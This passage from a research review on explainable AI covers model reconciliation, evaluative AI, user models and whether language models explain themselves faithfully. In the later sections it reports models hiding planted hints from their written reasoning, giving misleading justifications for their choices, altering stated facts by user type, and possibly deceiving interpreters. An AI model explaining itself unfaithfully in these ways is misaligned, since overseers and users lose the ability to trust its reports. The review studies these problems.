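A program can also use a user's objections to learn what she is missing. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents DR-Arg, a system that starts without any user model. The user can ask for a reason, object to it, or acknowledge that she understands it without committing herself to agreeing. The program can support its claims and answer her objections.

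With the digitalis rules, the patient might ask why his dose is lower. The program replies that an excitable heart under digitalis is at risk of fibrillation, so he needs a lower dose. He objects that his heart has calmed down. The program answers that his calcium is high, which makes the heart more excitable. His objection reveals the false belief, so the program does not have to guess it in advance.

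Vasileiou and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary model reconciliation. In their study, 97 people tried to find out why a household robot was disconnected from the internet. One group got a single explanation, which the program computed from an assumed user model. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test.

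| | People | Score out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between the groups is very large, but the first group's score of 0.30 is worse than chance. Each test question had four possible answers, so people guessing at random would average 1.0. The low score suggests that the single explanation either gave people definite wrong ideas or failed to correct the ones they had picked up from the introduction to the story. For instance, one question asked why the robot's app showed a working connection. The app was out of date, but a reader could easily conclude that the robot was connected.

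The dialogue group also had access to more information, so the study can't separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of reading more answers. A third group that read all the answers on one page would have helped. People who asked several questions may also have been more motivated from the start. Still, the result suggests that relying on a user model is risky. The single explanation was minimal relative to what the program assumed people knew, and it served them very badly.

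Other researchers keep the user model but represent the user's beliefs as probabilities, as in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024). An explanation must make the decision more probable for her, much as Gärdenfors required. It can also mark some of her beliefs as false, provided that dropping them makes the new statements more credible. For example, the patient may have to give up the belief that his heart has calmed down before he can accept that calcium excites it.

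Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, went on to estimate such probabilities during a dialogue. Their system, Persona, considers every possible situation $m$ and estimates how probable the user finds it. When someone puts forward an argument $A$ and the user's confidence in it is $p$, Persona updates its estimate:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p \cdot \dfrac{P(m)}{P(A)} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m \\[2ex] (1-p) \cdot \dfrac{P(m)}{1-P(A)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

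The statements "high calcium excites the heart" and "my low dose means I am recovering" can be true or false in four combinations, and Persona starts by giving each combination a probability of 0.25. When the patient asserts with confidence 0.9 that he is recovering, the two combinations in which this is true rise to 0.45 each, and the other two fall to 0.05 each. The program then presents an argument that calcium excites the heart, which the patient rates at 0.7. The combination in which both statements are true rises to 0.63. He has largely accepted the rule about calcium but still thinks he is recovering. A program with this estimate has good reason to address the false belief directly.

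Persona also allows for people who use the confidence scale differently. Two settings convert a user's stated confidence into a probability, so that one person's 0.6 might count as 0.67, and the system learns these settings from earlier rounds of the conversation. To test it, Tang and colleagues had 184 people discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue, and Persona predicted the ranking. Its predictions were significantly better than those of older methods in nearly every round. They were also better than those of a version that used the same settings for everyone, though only in the second, third and fourth rounds and not in the fifth. When the task was to predict how much people believed particular arguments, learning individual settings brought no significant improvement over the simple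 update.

This is good evidence that a program can learn something about a user's beliefs from a short argument. The study didn't test whether the user benefits, because nobody received an explanation chosen using the estimate. Participants also picked their counterarguments from lists of three, so the system didn't have to translate ordinary speech into logic. Tang and colleagues plan to use these models to generate more persuasive arguments, which is the use that worries critics of user models.

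### Valid but not understood

DR-Arg has a proof that every completed dialogue succeeds. The program draws its arguments from a knowledge base that entails the decision, so once the user adds enough of them to her own knowledge and drops anything that conflicts with them, her knowledge entails the decision too. The proof is correct, but it defines success as a relation between two sets of formulas and assumes that she takes in everything she reads. In the experiment, people who could question the robot still got about a third of the test questions wrong.

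All the logical versions of model reconciliation rely on this assumption, the third part of the statement view, because they update the user model as soon as the program displays a sentence. But a patient who reads the three rules about his heart might forget the first by the time he reaches the third. He might also remember all of them without noticing that they fit together.

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of symbolic methods, points out that a program is not explainable just because it reasons in explicit steps. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which one group of people studies examples of a task and another studies a machine's explanation of what it has learned about the task. Both groups then work on new cases, and the explanation counts as useful only if the second group does better. Earlier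 explanations of logic programs had helped people learn, but experts had to write templates by hand in each new subject to turn the valid derivations into readable text.

Model reconciliation also requires identifying which conclusion the user cares about. In the worked example, $\varphi$ was the lower dose, which the patient can derive after reading three rules and giving up one false belief. But he can't work out from the derivation whether to take tonight's tablet.

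## Can users work out the explanation for themselves?

A patient asking about tonight's tablet might be helped more by a way to look for the answer than by a derivation of something they didn't ask about. Many of the critics who called explanation an interaction favoured helping users explore in this way. If users have to reach understanding themselves, a program could supply good material and ways of exploring it, and might not need to work out what each user is missing. XAI projects would also avoid the dialogue and reasoning over world knowledge that made modelling the learner so daunting.

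Mueller and colleagues advised developers to "build explanatory systems, not explanations". They wrote that an algorithm's first output rarely explains much, so developers should add instructions, tutorials, comparisons and interfaces that people can explore. They also listed user models, but most of what they recommended works without one.

### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

During DARPA's program, Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller drew up a scale of how much a system helps users who are trying to make sense of it. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents a later version, with seven levels above a null level at which the user can only guess. The digitalis program could offer something at each:

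| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | Calcium, highlighted in the blood test |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Patients whose dose suited them |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Patients who got too much |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | "If calcium is above 10, multiply the dose by 0.75" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | It ignores weak kidneys |
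| 6. Exploration | A way to change a case and see the result | A form for altering the calcium level |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | An exchange from which both sides learn | The cardiologist corrects a rule, and the program revises its advice and its explanations |

The explanation "because serum calcium is high" would score 1. At level 6, a cardiologist who suspects that the program takes weak kidneys into account can change the kidney result and see whether the output changes, without searching the records for a similar patient.

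Three researchers used the Scorecard to rate 34 published XAI systems and gave many of them low scores. A film recommender that showed how many people had rated each film highly scored 1. Another system scored 6 because it explained why it had labelled a picture "toad" by identifying what would have to change, such as the bumpy skin, for the label to be "frog". The first two raters agreed on only about half the scores, and the team reached full agreement by discussing the rest and revising the definitions. A system gets the score of its best feature, so a single what-if tool is enough for a 6. One tool for surgeons scored 6 even though it told them little about how a change would affect the predicted outcome.

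The Scorecard rates material without considering who will receive it, which is a little odd given that it came from the interaction view. It also has no level for the kind of justification Swartout wanted, and MYCIN would have reached level 4 just by printing Rule 543. A user who changes the calcium figure can find out that the dose falls when calcium rises above 10, but not what calcium does to the heart.

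*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* describes level 7, the top of the scale, as the point where an explanatory system becomes indistinguishable from an intelligent tutor. It also says that an effective tutor needs a model of how the user understands the task.

### Learning where a system fails

Software tutorials usually show a program working. In 2011, Mueller and Klein argued for tutorials that also let people see it fail, so that they learn its limits. A tutorial for the digitalis program might present a series of patients and ask the cardiologist to guess each dose before seeing the program's. After seeing it recommend alarming doses for three patients with weak kidneys, she would know when to distrust it. Such tutorials matter most for systems that fail in ways nobody would expect from a person, such as an image classifier that mistakes a turtle for a rifle.

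A failure tutorial needs no user model, because everyone who relies on the system should know where it fails. But the system's designers have to find the failures first, and the tutorial goes out of date whenever they retrain the system.

Users can also explain a system to one another. A nurse who notices that the program reads one laboratory's calcium results in the wrong units could add a warning to a list shared by the whole ward. The nurse knows what other nurses know and what they are trying to do, which is the information a user model would otherwise have to supply. A mistaken warning could spread just as easily, so someone who understands the program should check the list.

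### Bluster and Prudence

Tim Miller, who had written with Hoffman and Clancey, proposed a more radical change. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller put the choice to the audience at a talk, three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. He thought most XAI resembled Bluster, and proposed systems that work like Prudence, which he called evaluative AI.

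His main example is a program that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. It sets aside four of seven possible diagnoses as unlikely and lets the doctor choose which of the other three to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. She can then ask about melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind.

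In evaluative AI, the user is trying to explain the patient's symptoms, rather than the program's diagnosis as in most XAI. The program's own reasoning matters only as far as it affects the quality of the evidence. The program doesn't have to guess what she believes, because she tells it which hypothesis she is considering. One precedent, cited by Mueller and colleagues, is Langlotz and Shortliffe's 1989 work on programs that criticise a user's plan.

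Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Trainees who became fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A program that only gives reasons for its own recommendation offers such people little help in testing their conclusions.

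### Thinking before the answer appears

A simpler remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the program's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to click for them, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first.

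| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Thinking first undid some of the harm of bad advice, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Thinking first made no difference overall, presumably because participants also rejected more of the good advice. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy mental effort, got most of the benefit.

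### Withholding the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked whether people learn anything from a program's explanations. Participants saw pairs of meals and decided which contained more of some nutrient. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact came up once before any help, once with help and once afterwards. Three experiments tested three designs. In the baseline condition of each, people got no help and found out only whether they were right.

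Each score in the table is roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Someone who began with half the answers right and scored 0.34 would end with about 67% right. Baseline scores are in brackets.

| Design | People | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Own choice first, then both | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
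| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs helped people while the help was available, but only explanations without recommendations led to more learning than the baseline. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with 270 new participants and got the same pattern. They had expected people who chose first to learn more too. They suggest that these participants may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer, without combining the explanation with what they knew.

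This is good evidence that people learn more when they have to finish the reasoning themselves. It is weaker evidence for exploration, because the participants didn't explore. The program gave them exactly the fact they needed for each question, and it is easy to get from a sentence about avocados to the plate with an avocado on it. A patient would have to infer much more if the digitalis program withheld the dose and told him only that his serum calcium was high. The simulated AI was also always right, and the explanation was more prominent on the screen when there was no recommendation beside it.

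### Testing evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with its rivals. They measured how strongly a feature $x$ supports a hypothesis $h$ by its weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

where $\bar{h}$ means that $h$ is false. Suppose that 40% of cheap houses are old, compared with 10% of other houses. Old age then adds $\log 4$ to the case for "cheap". A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

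In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
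|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The evaluative group had the best score and took no longer than the others. The group given only evidence had the worst score, though its design was the closest to the one that had worked so well for nutrition. Withholding the answer helps only if people can work one out from the explanation, and members of this group often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

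The model was wrong about half of the houses, which favoured the evaluative design. If the percentages in the table held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw its predictions would wrongly agree or disagree with it in about 23% of cases, compared with 27% for the evaluative group. The evaluative design would produce fewer of these errors only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time.

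A program that displays all the evidence without recommending an answer can also mislead users, because the evidence itself may act as a recommendation. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone in the evaluative group chose medium. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence.

A later experiment was less encouraging. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the other participants, including people with no AI. They were also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

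Benk and Miller found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before accepting a theme, and that adding an explanation lowered it most. People who explored without a recommendation required roughly as much evidence as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, and warn that in a criminal investigation it could lead to false accusations. That is a fair concern, but participants were very cautious to begin with and more likely to miss a real theme than to accept a false one. For them, a slightly lower threshold brought the two kinds of error closer to balance. The exploring group's threshold was also not far from that of the group given recommendations without explanations.

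### Who explores, and where they look

Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. In one of his group's studies, many expert board gamers hardly engaged with their AI assistant's advice or explanations. Even in the nutrition experiments, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone (0.39) than the others did (0.26). The preference for Prudence at Miller's talk may be weak evidence of what people want halfway through a shift.

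Exploring also takes time and effort. Miller recommends evaluative AI for fairly important, infrequent decisions, when a person is accountable and has time to consider the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, describes it as best suited to expert work with serious consequences, and notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

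A false belief also affects where people look for an explanation. The patient who thinks his low dose means he is recovering would probably test that idea first. If he had a form for changing his details, he might enter a better night's sleep or a longer walk and leave calcium unchanged. Evaluative AI might serve him better. If he proposed "I am recovering" as a hypothesis, the program could show him the evidence against it, provided its developers had included recovery among the hypotheses it can assess.

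*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that anticipate a person's mistake with explanations that respond to their actual answer. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One version of the program predicted a likely wrong answer, using a model of how laypeople choose, and then explained why its own choice was better. For a character who wanted to lose weight, it might point out that running is a cardio exercise and pilates is not. Another asked for the person's choice first and responded to that. A third compared its choice with a random alternative.

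| Help during the task | Correct answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more when the system predicted their mistake than when it gave an ordinary explanation. They also learned more than when it asked for their answer first, but that difference could be due to chance. People who had to answer first felt less competent and less in control. Neither method made people less likely to follow bad advice than ordinary explanations did. They followed it nearly 60% of the time in all three cases.

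The program used a single model of the average layperson, so the experiment supports anticipating common mistakes more than modelling each user. A developer could collect the common mistakes about digitalis once and write the answers into the program. That would help the patient if many others also mistake a low dose for a sign of recovery, but addressing an unusual misunderstanding would still require a question or a model of the individual user.

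Exploration is probably enough for a cardiologist who wants to know how the program accounts for weak kidneys. She knows which figure to change, can judge whether the new dose makes sense, and will use the program often enough to make the effort worthwhile. An engineer looking for faults is in much the same position. A program that can anticipate what someone is missing is more helpful when that person doesn't know what to ask or has to decide before there is time to find out, and both are true of the patient tonight.

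## Can language models explain without a separate user model, knowledge base or logic?

The patient could also type his question into a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer in plain English, take follow-up questions and draw on far more medicine than MYCIN's 450 rules contained. In 2020, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller thought that natural language, dialogue and reasoning over world knowledge would make an already hard problem much harder. Language models have removed much of that difficulty without anyone writing rules or a user model for them.

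But he might be asking why people with high calcium need less digitalis or, if the language model itself recommended the dose, why it recommended that dose. The model could answer both questions with the same paragraph on calcium and heart rhythm. That paragraph answers the first question correctly if the medicine is right, but it answers the second correctly only if his calcium led the model to lower the dose. If the model lowered it because of his age, the paragraph gives the wrong reason for the decision, even though the medicine is right. Tests of how well language models teach therefore can't establish how well they explain their own recommendations.

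### Each side models the other

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make a hopeful case for agentic interpretability, in which a language model forms a model of a person to help that person understand it through conversation. The language model takes some initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that nobody asked for. Over several turns, either side can clear up misunderstandings, and the person builds a better mental model of the language model. This is the stronger form of the interaction view, in which explaining is an activity that both sides take part in.

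Kim and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think the user model is essential. Without one, a language model has to guess what each person needs or cover everything at length, and users have to keep repeating that they don't know string theory, for example. Kass and Finin argued much the same in 1988. Unlike them, Kim and colleagues don't require the user model to be a separate component. If the patient says he doesn't know what serum is and the chatbot avoids the word from then on, they count this as an implicit user model. A program could also keep an explicit one, such as an organised graph of what he understands and what confuses him.

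Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a conversational version of the chess program AlphaZero infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability. In another, researchers switch off or amplify parts of a language model while asking it to explain what changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

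Kim and colleagues tested none of this, and they acknowledge that experiments are hard to control or repeat because each user's replies shape the explanation. For safety-critical work with models that may be deceptive, they consider direct inspection of the internals a better fit. They also write that models have little understanding of why they sometimes perform well and sometimes badly. This is a large concession, since knowing the user helps little if the model doesn't understand what it is explaining. They respond that the person and the model can find out together by trying questions, but this again requires the effort of exploration.

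### A user model that nobody built

Do language models really form a picture of their users? Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from 2023:

1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.
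2. They fed these to LLaMa2Chat, added the opening of a sentence about the user's age (or other trait), and recorded the model's internal activity at that point.
3. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activity, to recover the trait.
4. They pushed the activity towards a different kind of user and checked whether the answers changed to match.

The best probes were right for 94% to 98% of conversations not used to train them. For the last step, the researchers trained a second set of probes and wrote 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 compared the answers for contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and matched them to the right users for 93% to 100% of the questions.

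One of the changes was alarming, because a user model should not alter what the system presents as fact. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the four traits beside the chat and let people correct them. In a test with 19 participants, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Over the whole conversation, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A man who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his status to low and got an eight-day one. Three people found that the answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. Some participants were uncomfortable seeing such guesses,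 though one said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it.

So a language model can acquire something that works like a user model without anyone designing it. It is crude by the standards of the 1980s, because the four traits sort users into types, as "novice" and "expert" do. A good explanation of the dose depends on whether the patient believes he is recovering, and the probes did not look for beliefs of that kind. The hidden model is also hard to inspect. Anyone could read GUMAC's list of what it had inferred about an investor, while Chen and colleagues needed access to the network's internals and thousands of conversations to read four traits.

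### Writing for a reader of a given level

A language model doesn't have to guess who the reader is if it is told. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. They assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had language models answer each one for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education.

In the first study, people playing the role of educators read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and judged which level each answer suited. Three people judged each answer, and the majority judgement matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Most answers seemed to suit high school readers. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected answers from the web, taking the lowest-level ones from a forum for simple explanations and the highest-level ones from research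 papers. The judgements of these answers matched the intended level 79% of the time.

The answers for graduates were longer and used rarer words. But on the Flesch reading ease scale, where a text that an eleven-year-old finds very easy scores about 90 or more, GPT-4's answers averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates. These averages all correspond to roughly high school or college reading.

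The second study asked readers about their own needs. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew, which is a reasonable practical version of Clancey's view of what makes an explanation satisfying. If an answer contained nothing new, the reader got the version for the next level up. If the new concept didn't connect with anything the reader knew, they got the version for the next level down. Readers found GPT-4's answers about 20% less informative than those from the web. Physics graduates did worst, getting an informative answer at their own level for only 19% of the questions, even though the study included only answers that had seemed to suit their intended level in the first study.

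These results count against the idea that a label such as "graduate" can replace a user model. They are weaker evidence about today's language models. The GPT-4 tested dates from 2023, and a newer model may well adjust better. Joshi and colleagues also used one plain instruction and allowed no follow-up questions, though conversation should be a language model's greatest advantage over a web page. The researchers chose the web answers themselves, and they knew exactly what each level was supposed to mean.

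### Knowledge without a page to turn to

A language model contains a great deal of knowledge, but not in a knowledge base. A cardiologist who doubted XPLAIN's statement about calcium could find and correct it in the domain model, which would change both the program and its explanations. A language model has no entry for calcium to correct, because its knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, mixed with any errors from the training text.

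*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes how some New York lawyers submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. Better models make such mistakes less often, but asking the same source twice is still a poor check. Sarkar recommends tools that rely on something outside the model, such as citations that a user can follow. For medical questions, these citations are a good substitute for a knowledge base because the patient or his cardiologist can read the cited page, but they can't show whether the model used that page to choose the dose.

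### Asking a model why

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes using language models to explain themselves as a continuation of MYCIN's explanation system. The purpose is the same, but the method is very different. MYCIN printed the rule it was applying when a doctor typed WHY, whereas a language model asked why it gave an answer runs again and generates more text in the same way it generated the answer.

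Sarkar argues that the second run has the question and the answer to work from, but no record of the parameters and internal activity that produced the answer, so its text can reflect them only by luck. He calls such texts "exoplanations", because they stand outside the thing they appear to explain, and proposes that chatbots display a warning with them. He still thinks they can help people question an answer, and notes that someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the network arrived at it.

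The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so whatever makes it give weight to a patient's age when it answers may also affect the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model may contain the information that explains its answer, but that nothing guarantees the computation behind the explanation uses it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

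*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. People also explain themselves unreliably: in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

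Fidelity is also hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test relies on a proxy, and that different proxies may capture different things. A common test is to alter the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that even removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output, so a change may have little to do with the stated reason.

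### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a more practical test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a language model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient, the decision and another real patient who differs in at most two respects. It predicts what the first model will decide about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brings:

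$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where Acc is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they bring 10 of a possible 30 points, and the score is about 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Even a perfect explanation could not have scored 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 36%, and its highest possible score was about 78%.

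Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the other case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, a Qwen 3 model instead of a GPT-5 one). If a model has special access to its own reasons, its own explanations should be more useful than these replacements.

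| Models explained | Score with own explanations | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take them as evidence of self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations were about nine tenths as effective, so most of what a model's own explanations convey is what any capable model would guess about why a model might give that answer. Only a small part seems to come from the model's knowledge of itself.

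This is still the best evidence that self-explanations are worth reading. It doesn't show that people would benefit, because all the predictors were AI models, which presumably read every word. Scores also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas, so a good result on one subject may not carry over to another.

### Teaching a model to disclose its reasons

Self-explanation might improve with training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the goal with an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and has to say whether this was to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful". If adding the word "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the model's answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention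 the secrecy.

They check many such pairs. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be 1 if the added word changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word. The measure of faithfulness is the correlation

$$\text{Corr}(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{M})$$

A model scores zero if it always mentions the added word or never mentions it. Two small models, with 8 billion parameters each, started near zero. Cheah and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever it mentioned a word that had changed its answer or left out a word that had not. Scores rose as high as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions the models had not trained on.

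More surprisingly, when the researchers instead trained the models on examples to predict whether a word had changed their answer, the models became good at it but still failed to mention those words when explaining their answers. The habit of disclosure learned from random added words also carried over only weakly to phrases expressing the user's opinion, and in only one of the two models. Even a model that mentions a factor, such as calcium, could still be wrong about how it used that factor.

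In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe which inputs, such as the names of cities, set off a particular pattern of internal activity. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own patterns, compared with 40 for an untrained copy and 70 for a different model of the same size. Close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from looking inward.

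In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that anyone has yet shown language models introspecting. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the same labels from the input alone. Other experiments had shown that models could sometimes detect when researchers altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often mistook this for tampering, which suggests they were detecting that something was unusual without identifying its cause.

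A cardiologist doesn't need to know whether a model observed its own habits or inferred them, as long as it describes them accurately. She can likewise learn how a colleague prescribes from someone who has worked with him. Introspection matters more when there is nothing to check the account against. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives reason for caution in such cases, because it found that reports like "I'm uncertain" shifted with the wording of a task while the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same.

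### Reasoning that helps the model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that looks like symbolic inference. Developers train these models to reach right answers, and the text that best helps a model do this may not suit users as an explanation.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), using questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. (Kambhampati's group also developed model reconciliation.) They trained four small models on the correct answers and one of four kinds of text: the reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it written afterwards, and steps from a conventional algorithm that were guaranteed to be correct. They also showed each kind of text to 25 people, who rated five examples from 1 to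 5.

| Average rating | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but people found it the hardest to read. The correct steps were the easiest to follow but helped the models least. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately from the reasoning text that improves a model. A companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), finds that reasoning text can improve a model's answers even when it is incorrect.

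The ratings don't measure how much anyone understood, and testing four small models on one kind of question can't establish a general rule. The advice is still sensible, but a separate explanation is another text that may not match what the model did. A patient who reads a clear summary of unreadable reasoning has to trust both that the summary is accurate and that the reasoning produced the dose.

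### Looking for Danny's keys

Some researchers conclude that explanation requires explicit knowledge and inference. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) write that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". They accuse XAI researchers of redefining explanation as a plausible after-the-fact rationale. Their own agents reason with an ontology (a map of concepts) and display each step in on-screen panels.

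In their demonstration, a man named Danny has lost his keys in his apartment. He isn't there, so he asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find them. The vehicle is in charge.

1. Both robots translate Danny's request from English into concepts from the ontology, each with a single meaning.
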